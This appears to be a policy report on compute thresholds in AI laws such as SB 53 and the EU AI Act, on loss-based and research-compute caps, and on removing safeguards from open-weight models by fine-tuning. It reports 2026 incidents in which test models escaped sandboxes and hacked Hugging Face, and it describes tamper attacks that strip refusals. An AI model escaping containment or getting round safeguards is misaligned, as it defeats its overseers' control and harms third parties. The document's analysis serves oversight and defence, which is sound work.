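In the next table, both lines start at the same point, with F at 10²⁶ operations and P at $70 million, and hardware improves 1.49-fold a year. Estimates of gains in algorithmic efficiency vary widely, so the table shows both 3-fold and 10-fold annual gains. Effective compute is the number of operations that would have been needed at the start to get the same result.

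| After three years | Line at 10²⁶ FLOP | Line at $70 million |
|---|---|---|
| Price of crossing | $21 million | $70 million |
| Operations allowed below the line | 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Effective compute below the line, a = 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 8.9 × 10²⁷ |
| Effective compute below the line, a = 10 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 3.3 × 10²⁹ |

Algorithmic progress matters much more here than whether the threshold is set in FLOP or dollars. At the lower estimate of 3-fold progress a year, a developer can stay just under a fixed FLOP threshold and have 27 times as much effective compute after three years. Under a dollar threshold, it is 89 times as much. At 10-fold a year, the figures are 1,000 and about 3,300 times.

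SB 1047 would have covered only models above both its compute threshold and its dollar threshold, so the higher of the two would have determined coverage. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, so the dollar threshold was already the harder one to meet. After three years of steady hardware progress, it would have exempted runs of up to 4.7 × 10²⁶ operations. The exemption would have protected small companies well but missed increasingly capable models.

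A dollar threshold also covers different runs as rental prices change. At the September 2026 rent of $3.28 an hour, the same 10²⁶ operations on the same H100s would cost about $128 million, so a run that was exempt in 2024 would have come under the law. Newer chips might do the work for less, but a developer planning a run near the threshold would have to guess future rents, which a threshold set in operations doesn't require.

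An early draft of SB 1047 based its threshold on ability. It covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This was a threshold in effective compute, so better algorithms would not have weakened it. But developers would have had to predict test results before training, and benchmarks from 2024 soon became too easy to distinguish between strong models. The legislature replaced the clause with fixed figures.

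### How many models will cross

Developers are also spending more, which brings additional models over a FLOP threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many. They first projected the world's total AI compute, using a median growth rate of 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They then assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

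The simulation then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In Epoch AI's records for 2017 to 2023, models ten times as large together received about ten times as much compute. Kumar and Manning assumed that this pattern would continue and that the largest model would take between 5% and 50% of each year's total. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with varying assumptions and counted the models above each threshold. The table gives their median results. The first two columns of figures are running totals, and the last counts only new models.

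| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

The forecast's 90% intervals for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. The number of new models above each threshold grows every year because of how the forecast divides compute among models. If a group of models ten times as large gets ten times the compute, each tenfold range of sizes contains about the same number of models, around 15. The largest models grow by roughly 0.6 of a tenfold range each year, so about nine more models cross any fixed threshold each year than the year before.

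Raising the European threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶, would delay growth in the number of covered models by only about two years. The forecast is for 81 models above 10²⁶ at the end of 2028, close to the 77 forecast above 10²⁵ at the end of 2026.

Kumar and Manning tested the method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside their 90% intervals. This test gives limited support because they had drawn the method's assumptions partly from the same years. Epoch AI's later count is better evidence. According to Rijo, it had found 33 models above 10²⁵ by June 2025, already within the forecast range of 32 to 64 for the end of that year. The forecast for 10²⁶ may prove too high, since Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models were trained with less compute than that threshold, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

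Those 33 models came from 12 developers, so the number of models also overstates the number of regulated companies. Some models above the threshold fall outside the AI Act because nobody offers them in Europe, and the Act might not apply to some that reached the market before August 2025. On the other hand, companies that modify a model may take on duties of their own, and Epoch AI's records leave out models that attracted little notice.

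To cope with the growth, Kumar and Manning suggest that governments either hire more staff and lighten the duties on less risky models, or exclude some models altogether. They also examine a "frontier-connected" threshold, under which a regulator could, for instance, identify the largest training run every three months and cover any new model within a factor of ten of it. The last column of the table shows that this keeps the workload nearly constant, although assuming a fixed division among model sizes makes that result almost inevitable.

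But a threshold tied to the frontier rises with the leaders' spending. If the largest training runs grow 4-fold a year, the threshold rises 64-fold in three years. If algorithms also become 3 times as efficient each year, the effective compute available below the threshold rises about 1,700-fold, compared with 27-fold below a fixed FLOP threshold. A threshold tied to the frontier suits risks that come from being ahead of everyone else, such as abilities nobody has seen before. It suits biological weapons poorly, because a model doesn't become less dangerous when somebody else trains a larger one. Hooker's percentile has the same weakness if it is based on compute alone.

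### Routes under the line

Apart from general progress, a developer can use particular techniques to get a stronger model from less official training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos examine four techniques that companies adopt anyway to save money, so using them does not require bad faith.

- Fine-tuning adds training after the main run. They found that it improved a model's pre-training performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it reached 14.4% of the original compute.
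- Reuse starts from an existing model. Distillation is the best-known form, and it can save up to about 90% of the compute that training from scratch would take.
- Expansion enlarges a trained model by adding parameters and then trains it further, which saves between 20% and 76%.
- More computation at the time of use lets a model work longer on each question, for instance by reasoning at greater length or by trying many answers and picking the best.

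Unlike the others, the last technique requires no extra training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times as much computation per answer usually makes up for a hundredfold cut in training compute. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times as much can make up for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold cut. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that would normally need a model trained with 10²⁶ operations but might need only 10²⁴ if the model can make many attempts. None of the thresholds in that survey, including those of the AI Act and the revoked American order, counts computation at the time of use.

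This approach shifts the cost barrier from one large bill for the developer to a smaller bill for each use, because the user pays for the extra computation with every question. That makes it a poor way to serve millions of customers cheaply, but someone who needs only a few very good answers, such as a working attack on one computer system, may find it worth the price.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that inference scaling, in which models use more computation to produce answers, could undermine regulation by training compute. The effect depends largely on where developers spend the extra computation. If they spend it when customers use the model, its abilities depend on each customer's budget, and a figure fixed at the end of training cannot describe them. If they instead use it internally to generate better training data through long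 reasoning, the next model can become more capable without costing more to run. A law could count that work as training. The AI Act's recitals, the explanatory part of the law, already say that the total should include the generation of synthetic data.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a fix for each route. They would count fine-tuning compute once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. SB 53 now goes further and counts all of it. For reused models, they want regulators to allow for compute savings of up to tenfold, so a distilled model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations could count as 3 × 10²⁶ and cross the American threshold. They would make a similar adjustment for expanded models and also consider the compute used to run a model.

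The correction for reuse is rather blunt. Distillation sometimes saves far less than tenfold, and a small company that starts from a free open-weight model might acquire duties meant for the largest laboratories. The paper says that its estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. Adjusting for computation at the time of use is harder still, because a developer doesn't know beforehand how long customers will let the model run. Counting that computation would give up the main advantage that Heim and Koessler claim for compute, that everyone can know the figure before training starts.

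*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), by Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier, proposes seven principles for deciding what to count in the total. They are meant to leave developers few ways to keep work out of the count, avoid discouraging them from spending compute on safety, and give consistent results across companies and countries. Careful accounting can close gaps such as an uncounted teacher model, but it can't help when a developer needs less compute because of a better algorithm and reports every operation honestly.

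Ansari proposes keeping the thresholds as a first check and adding controls on how people use models, such as monitoring by the cloud companies that run them. Of 20 such mechanisms in the survey, 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. None would be adequate against a capable government that runs the model itself, and anyone who has a model's weights can remove its built-in controls by fine-tuning it.

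### Raising or lowering the line

A fixed FLOP threshold can cover too many developers and miss capable models at the same time, so moving it helps with one problem and worsens the other. To hold effective compute constant while algorithms improve 3-fold a year, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years. Chips would also be cheaper by then, so crossing the threshold would cost less than $800,000, and the law would cover many universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler accept that a regulator might lower a threshold because algorithms have improved, or raise it after learning that the models just above it pose little risk.

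Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed the Commission to raise the European threshold and ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, along with a way for providers to rebut the presumption of risk. In the United States, by contrast, Anthropic has since June 2026 proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵.

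These positions conflict less than they seem to, since the American state laws have a revenue test and the AI Act does not. With such a test, a legislature can lower the compute threshold without burdening small companies. The test still leaves a gap for developers with little revenue and a powerful model, such as a well-funded laboratory that hasn't yet sold anything. In California, that laboratory would still have the basic duties if it crossed the compute threshold, but New York's law would not cover it.

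The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it had not committed to a change, and observers expected tens of models to cross 10²⁵ within months, as Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in October. The Commission can change it on its own, but its delay resembles the four years in which the American government left its export limit on computers unchanged while ordinary machines caught up with it.

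California has a fixed timetable instead. The California Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update SB 53's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after. It must prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before they start training. Those criteria are close to Heim and Koessler's reasons for counting operations, so they favour a new compute figure over a test of ability. The department must also consider federal and international thresholds. It can recommend changes to the definitions, but only the legislature can make them.

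## Powerful models below the legal threshold in 2026

California's SB 53 requires a developer to report an incident only if the model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and the incident meets the law's definition of a critical safety incident. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into another company's systems, but the law did not require a report because the break-in did not meet that definition. In December, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year were below the compute threshold, so the law would not require it to report incidents involving them.

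### Why SB 53 missed the Hugging Face break-in

In late July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their sandbox (a closed test environment), reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. None of these incidents triggered SB 53, California's AI safety law, and the public learned of the Hugging Face hack because OpenAI chose to reveal it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

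That reporting threshold is mostly about physical injury and very large losses. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals or tampers with a frontier model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law reserves that term for dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
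- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Press accounts of the break-in mention no injuries and no losses near $1 billion, which rules out the first three. The fourth comes closest to applying, since the models got past OpenAI's controls. But a model can escape a sandbox without deceiving anyone, and the state would also have had to find that the escape made a catastrophe materially more likely.

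The definition of harm was therefore enough to exclude the incident. The compute threshold would have excluded it too only if neither model had passed 10²⁶ operations, and nothing the state or OpenAI has said in these accounts suggests that. OpenAI's proposed remedy also suggests that the definition was the obstacle. In August the company asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Neither change would alter the 10²⁶ threshold.

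But because the two conditions apply together, fixing one leaves the other in place. Under OpenAI's amendments, a developer still wouldn't have to report the same break-in by a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations. An earlier version of the bill might have covered such a model. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators satisfied the bill's opponents by excluding models below the compute threshold, raising the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation, which would have allowed updates to the threshold without a new law.

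State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed its predecessor, SB 1047. That bill's duties would have applied before training began, which might have helped with models that escaped during testing. But it also had compute and cost thresholds, so it would not have covered efficient models either.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). A state can often sue over damage regardless of how much the model cost to train, but it first has to know about the damage, and the reporting rule was meant to provide that information.

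### Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ operations

On December 4 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, wrote on X that people often overestimate how much compute the company's models need. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that many took far less. McCandlish credited much of the recent improvement to better algorithms.

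The estimates of algorithmic efficiency imply that this should have happened by about now. By the figures given earlier, three years of progress since President Biden's order have made 10²⁶ operations between 27 and 1,000 times as effective. Lack of money is probably not why Anthropic used less, since a leading developer can afford a run of that size. Lawmakers had assumed that a model below the threshold would be too weak to need watching, but that is no longer true for at least one leading company.

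McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and no accounting method, so it is hard to say how far below the threshold these models are. Under SB 53, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. If Anthropic counted only pre-training, a model it counted at 8 × 10²⁵ operations would cross the threshold once later training added more than 2 × 10²⁵. The figures may also leave out the compute used for a larger model whose outputs helped to train a smaller one.

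McCandlish was also talking only about released models. On the same day, Anthropic published test results for three internal models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Any of the three could be over the threshold. SB 53 also deals with unreleased models. The California Legislature's summary of the law mentions assessments of the catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its frontier models. A powerful internal model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations wouldn't count as a frontier model.

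The disclosure weakens one argument for counting operations. Heim and Koessler favoured compute partly because outsiders can check it. A cloud provider still can, but if McCandlish is right, people without access to the company's records had been guessing too high and would have assumed that the law covered models that it didn't.

Anthropic has an interest in this disclosure, which supports the case it has made since June for a lower threshold. But a lower threshold would also bring more of Anthropic's own models under the law. They may already be covered in Europe, because a model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations is above the AI Act's threshold. McCandlish didn't say whether any had also fallen below 10²⁵.

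### California's November 2026 report

Governor Newsom had ordered a review of California's AI laws in September. The state's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to individuals' apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and to AI agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat AI companies' security protocols. The Government Operations Agency consulted the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, including the law professor Gillian Hadfield and the philosopher Rob Reich. It published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18.

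The announcement, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), sets out three main recommendations:

- The state should set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers should check models throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies should report more kinds of safety incident and have verified ways to shut their models down, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
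- The state should be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

None of these would change the 10²⁶ threshold, but the first could make it much less important. If the baseline standards applied to every AI company, a developer couldn't escape them by training more efficiently. The second would extend reporting to incidents like the Hugging Face hack, as long as the wider rule didn't keep the old definition of a frontier model.

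Even a rule that covers all companies, whatever they spend, relies on expense for enforcement. Independent testers can examine the models of a dozen rich laboratories, but they could hardly examine those of every company that fine-tunes an open-weight model. California has only just begun to build that capacity. In September Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a process for certifying independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors.

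The recommendations would need legislation. Which companies to cover is still undecided, and Ziosi and colleagues expect such early decisions to shape how California manages AI risks for years. They also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The Department of Technology's first yearly review may still lead to a change in the compute figure.

### The dispute over a 10²⁵ threshold

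The most direct response is to lower the threshold. Anthropic has proposed that duties for large developers start at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), and in late November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation on AI safety. On November 30, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this threshold would impose costs on smaller developers that rich laboratories could absorb more easily, giving those laboratories an advantage. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks also said that the threshold was about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP used for leading models, so the rule would cover much less capable systems.

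McCandlish's disclosure four days later weakens this last point. If frontier Claude models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, the proposed threshold is less than a factor of ten below what they used. Some developers may well train with 10²⁷ operations, but a model no longer needs that much to be among the best.

The objection about cost is stronger, at least against a compute threshold used alone. At September 2026 rental prices, 10²⁵ operations on H100s cost about $13 million, which a well-funded startup can pay. Kumar and Manning forecast that at the end of 2026 there will be about three times as many models above 10²⁵ as above 10²⁶. But Anthropic's proposal applies to large developers, and a revenue test like SB 53's would exempt most startups. Sacks's objection therefore applies mainly to a law with no size test or a very low one.

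Even with a size test, the lower threshold would still depend on training being expensive, so it would weaken as algorithms improve and lawmakers would have to keep lowering it. A tenfold reduction offsets 2.1 years of algorithmic progress at 3-fold a year, or one year at 10-fold. More than three years have passed since Biden's order, so on either estimate a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 2026 covers less than 10²⁶ did in 2023.

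### Rules for companies instead of models

Another approach, which Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in a June 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, is to attach the duties to the developer. Regulators would decide which companies to cover by features such as how much they spend on AI research and development, and would then supervise each company's activities as a whole. This would cover every model that a large laboratory builds, including efficient models and those it never releases. It would have covered OpenAI's escaped models regardless of their training compute.

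SB 53's revenue test applies only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold, so a rich company whose models all stayed below 10²⁶ operations would have no duties under the law. A test of research spending would also cover well-funded laboratories that a revenue test would miss because they have no sales.

A spending test solves the problem that McCandlish's disclosure revealed, because a company with a large budget stays covered even if better algorithms let it use less compute. But the test still assumes that only companies with large budgets can build dangerous models. Suppose the law covered developers that spent $1 billion a year. A developer that spent $100 million would be exempt, but if algorithms improved 3-fold a year and chips 1.49-fold, its budget could buy what $1 billion buys today in about a year and a half. With 10-fold algorithmic progress, that would take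 about ten months. The rule would still cover the leading companies but would miss more and more of the developers close behind them.

### Limits on pretraining loss

Lawmakers could also measure what the training produces. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on November 22 that developers set limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. For each token in a test text, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, the loss is

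L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower loss means better prediction. Researchers also report perplexity, which is e^L, so they sometimes call the loss log-perplexity. A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, so the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and of one unreleased model. OpenAI proposes that developers agree not to cross a common limit, based on loss and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a specific milestone. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

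OpenAI's models are approaching such levels much faster than before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for loss on a test set of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken eleven months at the old rate and takes about seven weeks at the new one.

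Unlike a compute threshold, a loss limit still works when algorithms improve. A developer that reaches a loss of 0.70 has reached the limit, whether it spent $1 billion or $1 million. It can also monitor the loss during training and stop before crossing the limit. Tenobrus of METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but considers it much better than compute alone, because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

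Which companies need to agree to a limit still depends on how much it costs to reach it. An agreement among a handful of companies is enough only while no one else can afford to reach the limit. If that cost falls 10-fold a year, a developer with a hundredth of their budget can reach the limit in two years without having agreed to it.

The limit might speed this up. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that companies held back by a limit would still have reason to look for better algorithms. Those discoveries would pile up unused. Someone could leak or steal them, which would help other developers, and a company that later abandoned the limit could use them all at once. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because the delay is useful in itself, but they would prefer to limit algorithmic research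 as well.

### What the loss leaves out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three reasons why it makes a poor limit by itself.

First, pretraining loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A loss limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

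Larsen and colleagues make this objection more serious. They think it plausible that further reinforcement learning could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then probably build still more capable models without breaking the limit.

Kaplan's second reason is that a developer could easily make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives the letter a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test text makes the loss infinite. The model would still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one, and it may be unclear whether an unusual training method counts as cheating.

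Even honestly reported figures are hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, so that the negative logarithms of the probabilities they assign add up to 1,000 for both. A company that divides the text into 1,300 tokens would report a loss of 0.77 per token, while one that divides it into 1,800 would report 0.56. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared test set, though Pachocki's proposal doesn't say who should judge the results.

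Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would keep using the loss as a measure but also track a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. None of these three additional measures depends on the price of computing. But they all require a finished model, so a limit on them could delay the use of a dangerous model but couldn't guarantee that nobody trains one.

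### Caps on the share of compute spent on research

A limit can also apply to how a company divides its computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job on their chips and sort the jobs by whether they could make AI more capable. Experiments with new algorithms and training data would count as jobs that could, and serving customers mostly would not. The companies would publish the totals for each group, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check them. In one illustrative disclosure, 66% of a company's compute goes to making its AI more capable. A cap would move much of that compute to serving customers and safety research.

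Larsen and Dean's blog version of the proposal roughly estimates that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, by a year. The delay formula gives about the same answer. Cutting research's share of compute from 66% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.4. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that compute worldwide will grow 4.1-fold a year. If a company's total compute grows at that rate, the cap would make its research reach any given amount of compute about 12 to 13 months later. This assumes that progress depends only on the amount of research compute.

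The proposal addresses the weakness that McCandlish's disclosure exposed, because it counts the experiments that lead to better algorithms as well as the final training run. A company couldn't avoid the cap by training a strong model with few operations if it had used a great many to learn how.

But the cap assumes that research needs a lot of compute. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition of the work to be capped and treats any activity that needs little compute as negligible. This is reasonable if important discoveries require large experiments. Gundlach and colleagues' findings give this premise some support, since much of the gain from innovations such as the Transformer appeared only in larger runs. If AI systems became good at finding improvements through reasoning or small tests, a company could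 make rapid progress well within its cap.

Companies could also cheat, for instance by running research on someone else's chips or labelling it as safety work. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but they think stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Such auditing is probably feasible for a few large companies, but a small developer on rented chips would be much harder to audit.

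A California bill would put a version of this into law. On December 7, 2026, Attorney General Bonta and state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*. It would cap the share of compute that leading developers devote to recursive self-improvement and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. Developers would also have to publish monthly reports, checked by independent evaluators, on how much compute goes to safety and how much to greater ability. The state's emergency services office would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter, so neither would have to stay fixed for years as the old export limits on computers did. Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, which he did not name, so it would not cover a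 sixth developer that reached the same abilities cheaply.

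## The cost of removing safeguards from downloadable models

Before publishing an open-weight model, developers usually train it to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon. But anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove these refusals, and the developer can't stop them. The refusals therefore protect the public only to the extent that removing them takes money, skill or time.

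### Why refusals can't be enforced after release

A company that runs a model on its own servers can supplement the model's refusals by screening questions and answers, closing the accounts of people who misuse the model and fixing weaknesses as they are discovered. If it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for copies that run on other people's computers. OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight models, that it can neither add protections nor withdraw access after release.

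The downloaded copy still refuses harmful requests at first, but its refusals are learned behaviour, stored in the same weights as everything else it learned, and the user can change those weights. Published research has repeatedly found that removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier explanation of why safeguards can be removed. Fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities without changing them, so a model that declines to answer a question may still be able to answer it. A developer can try to make the wrapper harder to remove, or can keep the model from learning the dangerous material.

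### How researchers measure tamper resistance

Tamper resistance is the amount of fine-tuning a model's safeguards can withstand. Researchers measure it by attacking models and counting the training steps, examples or compute they used. Each step processes one batch of examples and updates the model's weights once. Step counts from different studies are hard to compare because batch sizes vary. O'Brien and colleagues used batches of 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens, so their longest test, of about 10,000 steps, came to roughly 300 million tokens. That test took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips.

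Researchers also have to decide what counts as failure. They mostly test for dangerous knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores 25%. But O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a standard biology test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. A common measure for refusals scores each answer from 0 to 1 by whether it complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing it is.

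An attack that ruins the model doesn't help the attacker much. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only attacks that lower a model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, one model's score on the test fell from 59% to 18%. The model looked very harmful because it complied so readily with harmful requests, but it probably couldn't have given anyone much practical help.

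A cipher designer can calculate how long a brute-force search will take, but nobody can calculate how long a model's safeguards will withstand attack, so a claim of tamper resistance covers only the attacks that someone has tried. A defence's designers also tend to report better results than outsiders do. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that designers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best defences lasted only several hundred when other researchers tested them.

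### Training a model to resist alteration

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, presented an early defence that withstood hundreds of steps in their own tests. Their method, TAR, rehearses attacks during training. They started with an open model of 8 billion parameters that already had an ordinary safeguard. In each of 750 rounds, the program simulated fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps, checked how well the safeguard had survived, and adjusted the original model so that later attacks would achieve less. The training minimised a weighted sum:

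total loss = a × (failure of the safeguard after a simulated attack) + b × (loss of ordinary ability)

The weights a and b set how much general ability the designers will give up for resistance. For biology, the designers weighted the first term four times as heavily as the second.

The results depended heavily on what the first term rewarded. When it rewarded large errors by the attacker, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. Rewarding uncertainty in the model's predictions worked better, because the model eventually learned to hold the attacker back throughout the attack.

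The researchers then tried up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions on weapons-related knowledge. A low score means the safeguard is working.

| Subject | No safeguard | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | Best older method after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 |
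| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 |

But TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was much less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting hazardous knowledge. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 73% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. Some kinds of fine-tuning that were not included in TAR's training still defeated the safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues also assumed that no attacker would use a large share of the original training compute, since that attacker could train a model without safeguards instead.

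In later tests, Hossain and colleagues found that a published TAR model scored about 18% on a harder general-knowledge test, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Most of that gap came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format. TAR lowered the score for the most harmful result from 0.88 to about 0.76. This retest measured refusals, so it doesn't overturn the 2024 results on knowledge, but it suggests that TAR reduces the model's ability too much for the protection it gives.

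Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering, and tried up to 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. For every model, at least one attack reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 while leaving most of the model's ability intact. They also added seven published defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. In smaller trials, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as those with 8 billion.

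Some defences helped against a weakened attack of at most 64 steps, with the best result cutting the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, the defences tuned in this way all had harmfulness scores of at least 0.82. A defence that helps only against weak attacks could still be useful, because a company fine-tuning a model for an innocent purpose can wear down its refusals without trying to.

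### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues removed the dangerous material before training. They compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on topics relevant to biological weapons, and a program checked every training document against the list. In the strictest version, the program discarded any document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed about 8% of the documents. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back.

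The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model. It ran for a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost about $9,400 at the September 2026 rent of $3.28 an hour. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on subjects other than biology.

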